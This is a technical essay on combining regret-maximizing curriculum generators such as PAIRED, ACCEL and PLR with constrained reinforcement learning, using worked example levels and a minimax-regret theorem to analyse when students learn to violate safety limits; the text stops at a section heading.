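# Combining safety constraints with regret-maximizing curriculum generators

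## How regret-based environment design and constrained learning work

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives numerical rewards that indicate how well it is doing. Training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Researchers have extended this method in two directions, largely in separate work. In environment design, a second system, the generator, builds or picks the situations the agent trains in. Many generators aim for situations that maximize the agent's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best achievable score. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must keep collisions, falls or other unsafe events within a set limit while it collects reward.

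Combining regret-based environment design with constrained learning creates a problem that neither has alone. An agent that obeys a safety limit will sometimes score less than one that ignores it, and the same shortfall can result from caution or from lack of skill. A generator that maximizes the shortfall could therefore steer training towards situations where obeying the limit greatly reduces reward, or even where no behaviour is safe. Whether this happens depends on how the generator measures regret and what the safety limit covers. Few experiments combine a regret-maximizing generator, a safety limit and an agent bound by that limit, so most of the evidence has to come from work that includes only some of these parts.

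### Levels, students and returns

At any moment in training the agent has a policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. One run through the environment is an episode: the agent starts somewhere, acts, receives a reward at each step, and carries on until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

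return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that gets out at step 20 earns a return of about 0.82, and one that needs 60 steps earns about 0.55. The policy or the environment may be random, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process (MDP) and consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a discount factor. If the agent sees only part of the state, such as the few tiles in front of it, the process is partially observable.

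Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that agents trained this way often cope badly with small changes to their surroundings. The usual remedy is to train on many variations, which someone has to choose. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer can easily state that the objects may lie anywhere and on top of one another, but will struggle to specify how often each arrangement should occur in training.

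An underspecified environment has free parameters, written θ, whose values the developer leaves open. In a maze, θ might hold the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point. In a robotics simulator, it might hold friction coefficients. Fixing θ produces an ordinary, fully specified environment, called a level, a term borrowed from video games. The agent in training is the student, and the system that picks θ is the generator. Papers also call the student the "protagonist" and the generator the "adversary" or "teacher". R(π, θ) denotes the expected return of policy π on level θ.

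### Regret, and the game it defines

The simplest generator picks θ at random, which is called domain randomization. It ignores the student's progress, and in a maze it scatters blocks and almost never produces a wall. A generator at the other extreme tries to find the level where the current student gets the lowest return. Nothing prevents it from choosing unsolvable levels, and a goal sealed behind walls yields the lowest return of all.

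Dennis and colleagues also saw this outside mazes, with a simulated one-legged hopper. The generator applied extra torques to the hopper's joints, and θ was a sequence of torques that changed from step to step. The experimenters raised a cap on the torques from a tenth of the student's own strength to its full strength over 300 training iterations, then put no further limit on the generator. After that, the return-minimizing generator pushed the student's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training.

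Regret is meant to avoid both failures. On a given level it is the best achievable return minus the student's return:

Regret(π, θ) = [highest R(π′, θ) that any policy π′ can reach] − R(π, θ)

On the sealed maze, the best achievable return and the student's return are both 0, so regret is 0 and a regret-maximizing generator gains nothing by building it. On a maze where a good policy would earn 0.8 and the student earns 0.1, regret is 0.7. The generator therefore favors solvable levels that the student still does badly on.

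Training then becomes a game in which the generator picks the level with the largest regret and the student picks the policy that keeps that largest regret small:

min over policies π, max over levels θ, of Regret(π, θ)

A policy that solves this problem is a minimax-regret policy. Dennis and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage's rule for choosing under ignorance, and they match domain randomization to Laplace's rival rule and return-minimization to Wald's. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards and the available policies, a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

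Regret measures how far the student's return falls below that of a comparator policy. Ideally, the comparator is the best policy for each particular level, so it can differ between levels, while the student must use a single policy on all of them. A student that cannot observe everything relevant about the level may retain some regret however long it trains. Regret depends only on return, so a hazard affects it only if the designer has written the hazard into the reward or if the hazard stops the agent from reaching some reward. When the student must also satisfy a separate safety limit, the designer has to decide whether the comparator must satisfy it too, because a comparator free to ignore the limit will often achieve a higher return.

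### The PAIRED loop

In practice nobody knows the best policy for each new level. The method of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), replaces it with a second learning agent, the antagonist. All three systems start from random behaviour, and training repeats the following cycle:

1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments it places one object at a time, starting with the student's position and the goal, and then adds obstacles. While it builds, it receives the whole grid, the step count and a random vector that varies its output.
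2. The student and the antagonist each play the finished level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return on the level minus the student's average return.
4. Each system updates by reinforcement learning. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the student receives its negative.

The student's reward includes the antagonist's return, but the student cannot affect that return once the level exists, so it learns to raise its own. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes PAIRED as training both agents to maximize their returns. The generator, however, affects both returns through the level it creates. It earns about zero if both agents fail or do equally well, and a positive reward when the antagonist does what the student cannot yet do.

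This produces a curriculum without anyone having to order levels by difficulty. If the reward favours quick solutions, as a discounted reward does, the antagonist scores highest on easy levels, so regret is highest on the easiest level that the student still fails. Once the student masters that level, the regret disappears and the generator has to build a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested the result on mazes that people had designed and that no agent had seen in training, with ten trials for each of five training runs. PAIRED students solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Students trained against a return-minimizing generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained with domain randomization never solved either. On the hopper, PAIRED kept the task solvable at full strength. These experiments used a generator, a student and an estimate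 of regret, but no separate cost signal or safety limit. They therefore help show whether regret produces levels a student can learn from, but give little evidence about whether the student behaves safely in those levels.

PAIRED also depends on the quality of its antagonist. If the antagonist has not mastered a level, PAIRED underestimates regret, and if it merely differs from the student, it can produce regret on levels where there is little to learn. Jiang and colleagues saw this second problem on a car-racing task, where the generator often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The generator must also build a whole level before it receives any reward, which makes learning hard, and Mead and colleagues report that such generators have difficulty producing varied levels.

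### Searching for levels and replaying them

Many later methods therefore search for good levels and keep them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced PLR, which draws levels from an ordinary random generator, lets the student play each one and stores a score for it. In the original version, the score is the average size of the student's prediction errors, meaning the gaps between the rewards it collected and those it expected. Levels the student always fails or always solves give small errors because the student learns to expect the result. Large errors tend to come from levels at the edge of its ability. PLR replays levels with a probability that depends on their rank by score, and it mixes in levels it has not visited for a long time because their scores are out of date. The 2021 paper on replay changed the method so that the student trains only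 on replayed levels and uses new random ones only for scoring. This improved the student's results on unfamiliar mazes and tracks, even though it learned from less data.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which evolves levels through small edits. ACCEL takes a level from the replay store, makes a few changes such as adding or removing a wall, runs the student on the edited level without training on it, and keeps the level if its score is high. The assumption is that levels with similar designs have similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built up complicated mazes, and its students reached an aggregate solve rate near 100% on held-out test mazes, compared with less than 80% for PLR. Some levels were grids with lava, but even there the student trained on reward alone, with no safety budget.

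None of these methods computes true regret, which would require the best policy for every level. ACCEL uses "positive value loss", which averages the cases where the student did better than it expected. Mead and colleagues remark that this seems a strange stand-in for regret, although it has worked well in practice. Another proxy compares the student's highest return so far on the level with its current estimate. Other methods don't use regret at all. Sampling for Learnability scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate, so levels solved about half the time score highest. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists regret, positive value loss and learnability as objectives for a generator. *COvolve* (2026) widens the setting by having language models write both the environments and the policies. All the scores described here come from returns, value estimates or success rates, so a crash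 affects them only if it changes those quantities.

### Cost, budget and the Lagrangian

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate from reward. A constrained MDP, a formulation that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, is an ordinary MDP with a second signal. At each step the agent receives a reward and also a cost, which might be 1 for touching a hazard and 0 otherwise. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), an early work that puts a "student" under such a constraint, the unsafe events are arrivals in a set of unsafe states that end the episode. Costs add up over an episode as rewards do. Writing R(π) and C(π) for the expected return and expected cost of a policy in one given environment, and d for the budget, the problem is:

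maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each unsafe event and train as usual. The trouble is choosing the penalty. If it is too small, the agent treats violations as a fee worth paying; if it is too large, the agent may refuse to move. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They work with the expression

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

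where λ, the multiplier, is a price per unit of cost. The policy maximizes L and the multiplier minimizes it. For a policy over budget, C(π) − d is positive and a rising λ can push L down without limit, so no such policy can win. For a policy within budget the lowest value comes at λ = 0, which leaves plain R(π). The policy with the best worst case over λ is therefore the highest-scoring policy that keeps to the budget, provided one exists.

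Algorithms approach this point by taking turns. With λ held fixed, the policy trains on the modified reward r − λc, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) spells out, so this half of the work is ordinary reinforcement learning. Then the multiplier moves. In the standard update, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives in its account of the method, λ takes a step of size η and never drops below zero:

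new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Suppose the budget is 1, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the current policy averages a cost of 3 per episode, λ rises to 0.7, and each unit of cost reduces the reward by 0.7 in the next round of training. If the average cost then drops to 0.5, λ falls to 0.65.

The multiplier therefore lags behind the policy's behaviour. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) describes it as a running total of past violations, which is why the cost tends to swing above and below the budget instead of settling beneath it. A method can end with a policy inside the budget after exceeding it many times during training. Constraint-violation regret is the total cost above budget over training, and it differs from the regret a generator maximizes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) separates the version that gives credit for episodes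 below budget from the version that does not.

### What the limit covers

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so individual episodes can exceed it. With a budget of 1 per episode, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 10 in the tenth is exactly within budget. That may be acceptable for wear on a gearbox, but hardly for collisions with pedestrians. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common forms of safety constraint, of which the limit on expected total cost is one of the most popular. Some of the stricter forms cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, require the total cost to stay under the threshold with probability 1, or apply that requirement to the cost of each step. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time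 Constraints* (2026) raises the same problem for multi-turn agents, since an expected-cost limit does not directly express whether each request stayed within its budget.

If costs are never negative and the budget is 0, a limit on expected cost amounts to a ban on any cost, because the average can be zero only if the cost is zero in essentially every episode. At any higher budget, the limit permits some cost, so results for a limit on the average do not carry over to a ban, or the reverse.

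A further kind of averaging appears once there are many levels. The constraint may apply to the average over levels,

average of C(π, θ) over the levels the generator proposes ≤ d

or to each level separately,

C(π, θ) ≤ d for every level θ.

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, draw this distinction for a simpler problem. A supervisor sees the operating conditions, picks one of several ready-made controllers for a quadrotor or a building, and then observes a loss and a cost. Their benchmark policy meets the budget on average, so it may exceed the budget under some conditions if it stays below it under others. They also give a version in which the budget holds under every condition. Their experiments had costs and budgets but no generator, since the conditions came from a fixed set of starting states or days.

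The averaged limit becomes less stable when a generator chooses the levels, because the generator then controls the average. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the student's progress shapes the distribution of levels while that distribution shapes the student's training. An unchanged policy could meet the limit at one point in training and break it later because the generator had moved to more dangerous levels. A run of harmless levels can also bring an unsafe policy within the limit.

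A limit on each level closes that loophole, but some levels may have no policy that can satisfy it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose only task is to avoid unsafe states under varying conditions, with no separate reward. According to the paper, training for average safety can produce a policy that does well in common conditions but fails badly in rare ones it could have handled. Training for safety in the worst condition has a different problem when that condition is impossible to handle, such as entering an extreme snowstorm at high speed. If every policy loses control there, they all have the same worst case, and the objective can't be used to choose between them.

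An infeasible level is one on which every policy violates the constraint. A trade-off level has a safe policy, but that policy gives up much of the reward. The two can look alike in the student's record because a cautious student earns little on both. They need different treatment because an infeasible level offers no safe behaviour to learn, while a trade-off level may be where the student most needs practice in giving up reward to stay safe.

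### Three example levels

Three small invented levels illustrate these distinctions. Each has two possible courses of action with known results, and a budget of 0.

| Level | Cautious policy | Return | Cost | Reckless policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | takes the safe route | 8 | 0 | takes the shortcut | 10 | 1 |
| B (trade-off) | stays put | 0 | 0 | crosses the hazard | 10 | 1 |
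| C (infeasible) | stays put | 0 | 1 | crosses the hazard | 10 | 2 |

On level A, the safe route is a detour that gives up a little of the reward. On level B, the goal lies beyond the hazard and there is no detour, so the only way to stay within budget is to give up the goal. Level C is like B, except that the starting tile is dangerous, so even standing still has a cost of 1. The cautious policy takes the safe route on A and stays put on B and C. The reckless policy takes the shortcut on A and crosses the hazard on B and C. With a budget of 0, the reckless policy breaks the limit on all three levels, and the cautious policy breaks it only on C, where no policy can comply.

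## What a regret-maximizing generator does with dangerous levels

PAIRED relies on regret to keep impossible levels out of training. The argument is that every policy does equally badly on such a level, so the generator gets no reward for building it.

Experiments by Dennis and colleagues support the argument for ordinary mazes. PAIRED's students did much better on unfamiliar mazes than students of the return-minimizing generator. The route from start to goal in PAIRED's mazes grew longer as training went on, and the student learned to solve the longer mazes. Students of the return-minimizing generator could not solve longer mazes than students trained with domain randomization, even when a population of such generators was used. On the one-legged hopper, where the return-minimizing generator had pushed the reward to zero in training, its student also did poorly when tested with changed mass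 and friction. The PAIRED student did better.

The same work also shows a practical limit. In one version of the maze task, the generator went through the grid cell by cell and could put an obstacle in any of the 169 free cells. Students trained this way solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 when the generator placed at most 50 obstacles. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the cell-by-cell generator, before training, too often built impossible mazes. Neither agent could learn from those, so regret gave the generator no signal for building better ones. A generator that starts with mostly impossible levels may therefore keep producing them, even though they earn it nothing.

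None of these experiments had a cost signal or a safety limit. The argument about unsolvable mazes extends to unsafe levels only if unsafe events lower the return, all policies do equally badly on levels where safety is impossible, and the generator estimates regret accurately.

### When the reward ignores cost

A constrained MDP keeps cost out of the reward, so a generator that computes regret from reward alone has no information about danger. In each of the three example levels, the reckless policy earns the highest return.

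| Level | Highest return | Cautious policy's return | Cautious policy's regret | Reckless policy's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B (trade-off) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C (infeasible) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The generator therefore sends a cautious student to B and C. Its objective doesn't favor either one, although B has a safe policy and C has none. PAIRED's argument doesn't protect against C, because C is impossible only under the cost limit. A policy that ignores cost can reach the goal in C and collect the reward that the student misses.

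On B and C, the student can lower its regret only by crossing the hazard more often. If it crosses in one episode out of ten, its regret on each level falls from 10 to 9, but its expected cost rises from 0 to 0.1 on B and from 1 to 1.1 on C. A student that trains on reward alone will cross more and more often until it crosses every time. Its regret is then zero on all three levels, so training looks complete by the generator's measure, even though the student breaks the safety limit on every level.

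If a constraint holds the student back instead, its regret on B and C stays at 10 however long it trains, so the generator keeps choosing those levels and the student misses practice on others. If the student has not yet found the safe route on A early in training, it may stay put there too. It then earns 0 and has a regret of 10 on all three levels. The student can earn more reward without breaking the limit only on A, but the regret scores don't distinguish A from B and C.

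These figures come from a calculation on invented levels. The push towards recklessness follows from the definitions, but none of the experiments described in this section tests it. A test would need to record safety cost separately from reward while a regret-maximizing generator chooses the levels. Dennis and colleagues measured returns and success rates. So and colleagues came closer in a small additional experiment, in which students had to save control effort while staying safe. They trained these students with a Lagrangian method and another safe-learning algorithm, but the levels came from domain randomization or their own method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, rather than PAIRED or ACCEL.

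### When harm comes in degrees

A designer can make regret respond to danger by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. This addresses the first problem, but the generator can still be rewarded for infeasible levels. Suppose the penalty is 12 per unit of cost. On level C, staying put then earns −12 and crossing earns 10 − 24 = −14. No policy is safe there, yet the reckless policy has a regret of 2 because it does more harm than necessary. PAIRED's argument assumes that every policy does equally badly on such levels, which isn't true when some failures are worse than others.

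Regret of this kind can usefully teach the student to limit the damage when some damage is certain, but it can also lead to the opposite behaviour, as the Lava World experiment shows. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) placed a student on a small platform surrounded by lava in a five-by-five grid. The generator could place the goal in any cell except the student's starting point, including in the lava. The student could see its own position but not the goal's. It received −1 for every step on which it had not reached the goal, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. Entering lava ended the episode with a reward of −15, even if the goal was there.

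When the goal is in the lava, the best a student can do is jump in at once, which scores about −15. A student that searches the platform until time runs out scores −20, so it has a regret of about 5 on a level it cannot solve. When the goal is on the platform, one or two steps away, the best return is close to zero, and a student that jumps into the lava has a regret of well over 10. The generator can therefore gain from either kind of goal, depending on what the student does.

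Lanier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the goal:

- The return-minimizing generator learned to put every goal in the lava. The student learned to jump in immediately, since searching only added to its losses.
- Domain randomization also put most goals in the lava, because most of the available cells were lava. To do well on average, the student learned the same behaviour.
- The regret-maximizing generator used both kinds of goal, with a majority on the platform. Its student still fell short of the best possible worst-case return on the platform goals.
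- The method the paper proposes, FARR, fines the generator for goals in the lava. Its student achieved the best worst-case return on the platform goals.

Regret thus reduced the share of impossible goals but did not eliminate them. Poor estimation is unlikely to explain this in such a small grid, because the experimenters trained a separate policy for each goal to measure the achievable return. They also solved the game with a slow but dependable procedure that builds a collection of policies for each side and repeatedly computes the best mixture. When they trained all the agents at once, as the original PAIRED does, the policies cycled and the worst-case return on platform goals never rose above −9.

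The regret persists because the student cannot see the goal. If it could, it would walk to a goal on the platform and jump at once if the goal was in the lava, leaving no regret on either kind of level. Instead, it must use one policy for both, so some of its regret is irreducible and the generator can keep getting rewarded for placing goals in the lava.

Feasibility means something different in this experiment than in a constrained MDP. Lanier and colleagues call a level feasible if some policy can reach a chosen return, here −10, which is a threshold on reward with no budget for cost. If a designer instead counted each entry into lava as a cost of 1 and set the budget at 0, every lava-goal level would have a safe policy, which is to stay on the platform for 20 steps and accept −20. By that standard it is a mild trade-off level, on which safety lowers the best achievable return by about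 5 points. The comparator on that level is a policy that jumps into the lava, so the student can reduce its regret only by doing the same. Lava World's reward already included a penalty for entering lava, but the penalty was too small to make staying out the best choice.

The paper also reports tests on three simulated robots, where the generator controlled the distribution of horizontal pushes on the robot's torso. The return-minimizing generator consistently chose pushes too severe for any policy to reach even the lowest return threshold. Regret-trained students were robust across the feasible pushes only in some cases, such as the one-legged hopper and the two-legged cheetah at their highest thresholds, where only the gentler pushes are feasible. Lanier and colleagues explain that regret favours levels where better behaviour would change the return most, which are not necessarily the hardest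 levels a student can handle. Like Lava World, these tests measured regret but had no separate cost.

### When the generator has to estimate regret

The calculations so far use the true best achievable return on each level. In practice the generator relies on estimates of it, and errors in those estimates affect which dangerous levels the student sees.

PAIRED's estimate of regret can be too high on levels where luck matters, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the student's average. Suppose a rockfall wrecks the agent in half of all episodes, whatever it does, and a surviving agent earns 1. No policy can average more than 0.5, so a student that averages 0.5 has no regret. But if the antagonist plays four times, the chance that it survives at least once is 15 in 16, so the estimated regret is about 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44 on average. The generator would keep earning reward for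 a level where no agent can avoid the accident. The mazes of Dennis and colleagues had no such random hazards, but many dangerous situations outside mazes have them.

The antagonist can also inflate regret on easy levels, as it did in the car-racing task. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tracked this failure and found that the student's average return stayed below the antagonist's throughout training. After about two million steps, the tracks became much simpler because the antagonist still outscored the student on them. After five million steps, the student could not drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist. High regret may therefore mean only that one learner has fallen behind the other, not that the level is hard or hazardous.

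Mediratta and colleagues propose that the student learn partly by imitating the antagonist, which has already solved the levels. Their analysis does not include a safety limit. If a designer added one to the student alone, imitation would push the student toward violating it on level B, because the antagonist solves that level by crossing the hazard.

Methods that search for levels and replay them have no antagonist and use rougher scores. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether two common scores, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo (which uses the student's best return so far), pick out the levels a student can learn from. They used a trained student that steers a simulated robot by laser range readings, and collected 2,500 random levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. For each level, they compared the scores with learnability,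 p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate.

Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so scattered that it ranked levels the student had already mastered alongside useful ones. This showed in the levels the methods kept for replay. Averaged over training, the student already succeeded on 84 to 85% of attempts at PLR's stored levels and 94 to 97% at ACCEL's, compared with 59% at levels selected directly for learnability. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value estimation, because returns are hard to predict when a robot sees little of its surroundings.

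Because of this error, the student would face less pressure to cross recklessly than the table suggests. A cautious student never reaches the goal on B or C, so a generator whose scores favour success would seldom select those levels. The student would also get less practice on difficult levels that do have a safe solution. The robot received +4 for reaching the goal, −4 for a collision and a small penalty for coming too close to an obstacle. The experiment had no separate cost or budget, so a crash could affect the scores only through the return.

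A further test by Rutherford and colleagues suggests what would happen with better regret estimates. They had one generator score levels by the student's failure rate, which is close to true regret, and choose only among levels whose goal could be reached. Its students did as well as those trained on learnability. When the generator could choose from all levels, the same score performed poorly because it favoured unsolvable ones. Restricting the choice to solvable levels would not exclude dangerous ones, however. The student can reach the goal on B and C by crossing the hazard, so the generator could still choose both levels.

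In 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed a different regret estimate. They object to positive value loss because the student usually does worse than it expected on a hard level, not better. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one run with a high return, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Their replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), identifies moments when the student was on course for a better result than it achieved.

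At each point in an episode, the student's projected return is the reward it has collected plus its estimate of the reward still to come, with the usual discounting. If the estimates are correct and the environment contains no randomness, a policy can achieve the highest projection by repeating the student's actions up to that point and then acting as the student normally would. The best achievable return is therefore at least that high. MNA measures how far the student's later results fall below such peaks in the projected return and averages the gaps over the episode.

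Suppose a student gets close to the goal, where it expects a return of 0.8, and then falls into a pit and earns nothing. The lost 0.8 adds nothing to positive value loss, which counts only outcomes better than the student expected, but it adds a large gap to MNA. A generator that uses MNA should therefore select more levels on which the student fails just before the goal, provided that the failure reduces the student's return. Mead and colleagues report that MNA outperforms the earlier scores in their experiments.

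The new score can be high for impossible levels, a weakness the old scores largely avoided. This can happen when the student overestimates its chances on a level with a sealed-off goal, because it falls short of its estimate every time. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This rule removes impossible levels, but also hard ones the student has not solved yet. The rule does not check how the student reached the goal, so a single reckless crossing on level C would count as a solution and make the level eligible, although no safe solution exists.

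### Estimating regret when safety is the only goal

The tasks studied by So and colleagues separate the estimation problem from the other two. Their agents only have to avoid unsafe states, so reward and cost are the same signal. An episode returns 0 if the agent stays safe and −1 otherwise. On an infeasible level, every policy earns −1, so regret is zero. On a level where safety is possible, a policy that fails has a regret of 1. A generator that knew the true regret would therefore select exactly the levels where the current policy fails but a better one could stay safe.

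PAIRED, FARR and ACCEL nevertheless did badly at finding those levels. In one task, a hopping robot that started near a small gap between two platforms needed a difficult recovery movement to avoid falling through. Feasibility-Guided Exploration concentrated its training on the gap better than any of the three methods did. So and colleagues attribute much of the failure to errors in estimating regret, which they say have a different cause in each method.

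In PAIRED, the antagonist is also a learner and struggles on the same difficult levels as the student. If both crash on a level that is hard but solvable, their returns are equal and the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 1. The generator would receive the same zero for an impossible level, so it has no incentive to return to the hard one, and the antagonist gets no signal that would help it improve.

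FARR avoids this dependence by training a new policy from scratch on each level it evaluates. This takes a lot of computing, so with a fixed amount, better estimates mean evaluating fewer levels. In the comparison, each policy trained for 50,000 steps, and FARR added three levels per round. The estimate may still be wrong, because a policy can learn some hard levels only after practicing on easier ones. If it starts on a hard level, it may never become safe, and FARR would then treat the level as impossible.

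ACCEL's estimate takes little compute but relies on positive value loss. So and colleagues, citing Rutherford's results, say this measure favors levels that the student has already solved. Their version of ACCEL also has to run every episode to its maximum length before it updates the student, so the student gets fewer updates from the same amount of experience. Selecting levels by learnability does not solve the problem either, because a level on which the student has never been safe has a success rate of 0 and therefore a learnability of 0, even if a safe policy exists.

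These results weaken the case for relying on regret to sort dangerous levels, because they come from tasks where the original argument holds exactly. They do not show how the same methods would behave with a separate cost and budget, since the agents had no other reward to give up for safety.

### Whether training on hazards can teach avoidance

A generator that concentrates on dangerous levels may make its student safer. Training takes place in simulation, where a crash does little harm, and a student that rarely encounters hazards has little chance to learn how to avoid them.

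Good evidence for this comes from a driving task used by So and colleagues. The student shared a circular track with two other cars and sometimes had to squeeze between them. Random sampling very rarely produced situations that required overtaking. Feasibility-Guided Exploration devoted far more training to them than a rival method, which chose levels where several value estimates disagreed. The student trained with Feasibility-Guided Exploration learned to overtake safely, while the other student crashed. On the hopping task, Feasibility-Guided Exploration eventually devoted about a third of its training to the gap between the platforms, and its student learned to recover there.

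Results were more mixed for a harsher generator, which searched for the levels where the student did worst, even if those levels were impossible. In three of five environments, it ranked second at training the student to be safe on difficult levels where domain randomization had failed. But it was consistently the worst at keeping the student safe on the easier levels that domain randomization already handled safely.

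In all of these tasks only a crash lowered the return, so training on a dangerous level pushed the student towards avoiding crashes. If the reward ignores cost, training on level B instead makes the student better at crossing the hazard.

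## What minimax regret guarantees about constraint violations

If regret is estimated without error and the designer has built a penalty for violations into the return, a theorem by Dennis and colleagues seems to guarantee that a student with the smallest possible worst-case regret will behave safely wherever safety is possible. The theorem's conditions are strict, though, and whether they hold depends on how the designer sets the penalty.

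### The success-or-failure theorem

The theorem concerns tasks with a clear line between success and failure. It needs four conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every failure is worse than every success.
- The successes lie close together: S_max − S_min is smaller than the gap S_min − F_max between the worst success and the best failure.
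- The failures lie close together too: F_max − F_min is smaller than the same gap.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

If all four hold, every minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof starts with a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. On a solvable level, both this policy and the comparator succeed, so its regret is at most S_max − S_min. On an unsolvable level, both fail, so its regret is at most F_max − F_min. In both cases, its regret is smaller than the gap, S_min − F_max. A minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret can be no higher, so it is also smaller than the gap. A policy that fails on a solvable level earns at most F_max there, while the comparator earns at least S_min, so its regret is at least the gap. A minimax-regret policy therefore cannot fail on a solvable level.

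Neither domain randomization nor maximin, which maximizes the lowest return, has this property. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels, where a return of 75 or more is a success. One policy earns 75 on every level, and five others each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. The first policy averages 75 and the others average 80, so domain randomization, which trains for the average return, selects a policy that fails on one level in five. In a second example, one policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and another earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its lowest return is 0 rather than −1.

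Applying the theorem to safety means counting any violation of the limit as a failure, however much reward the student collects. The return must then separate safe episodes from unsafe ones. Reward alone doesn't do this on the three example levels, since the shortcut on level A earns 10 and the safe route earns 8.

### A flat fine or a price per unit

A designer can charge a flat fine P for any episode that contains a violation, or a price λ for each unit of cost. The example levels then have these returns:

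| Level | Cautious, flat fine | Reckless, flat fine | Cautious, unit price | Reckless, unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 − P | 8 | 10 − λ |
| B (trade-off) | 0 | 10 − P | 0 | 10 − λ |
| C (infeasible) | −P | 10 − P | −λ | 10 − 2λ |

With the flat fine, successes score from 0 to 8 and failures from −P to 10 − P. When P is above 20, the gap between them, P − 10, is larger than both the 10-point spread of the failures and the 8-point spread of the successes. The cautious policy meets the last condition because it is safe wherever safety is possible. The theorem therefore applies when the fine is above 20, and minimax-regret policies avoid the hazard on A and B.

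No value of λ is high enough with a per-unit penalty. When λ exceeds 10, the best failure scores 10 − λ and the worst scores 10 − 2λ, so the failures spread over λ points while the gap is only λ − 10. Raising λ widens both equally. When λ is 10 or less, there is no gap.

However, the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If λ is above 10 and the student can tell the levels apart, the cautious policy earns the highest priced return on all three levels. It therefore has no regret, while any policy that sometimes crosses has some regret. So minimax regret selects the safe behaviour even though the theorem doesn't apply.

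The flat fine satisfies the theorem but gives a worse result on C. Both policies incur the same fine there, so the comparator crosses the hazard to collect the 10. A minimax-regret student learns to do the same and incurs a cost of 2 where 1 would have been enough. The theorem allows this because it treats all failures alike. A designer who cares how much harm occurs, not only whether it occurs, has a reason to prefer the unit price even though it lacks the guarantee.

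### Students that act at random

The requirement that every return be a clear success or failure is restrictive, because a student that crosses in some episodes and stays put in others has an expected return somewhere in between. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) points out that the analysis behind PAIRED assumes a finite set of deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED trains a neural network that samples its actions.

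The difference can matter for safety. Suppose the flat fine is 25 and the student cannot tell B from C. If it always stays put, its regret is 0 on B and 10 on C, where the comparator crosses. If it always crosses, its regret is 15 on B and 0 on C. Staying put has the smaller worst case, as the theorem predicts. But a student that crosses in 40% of episodes has a regret of 6 on each level, which is the lowest worst case any mixture can achieve. This is the minimax-regret choice once random policies are allowed, and it breaks the limit in 40% of episodes on B, although always staying put would be safe.

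This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its first condition fails here. The mixed student's expected return on B, −6, lies between the best failure, −15, and the worst success, 0. A larger fine P lowers the crossing rate, 10/P, but never to zero. A per-unit penalty above 10 eliminates crossing, because staying put is then best on both levels.

### From regret to a bound on cost

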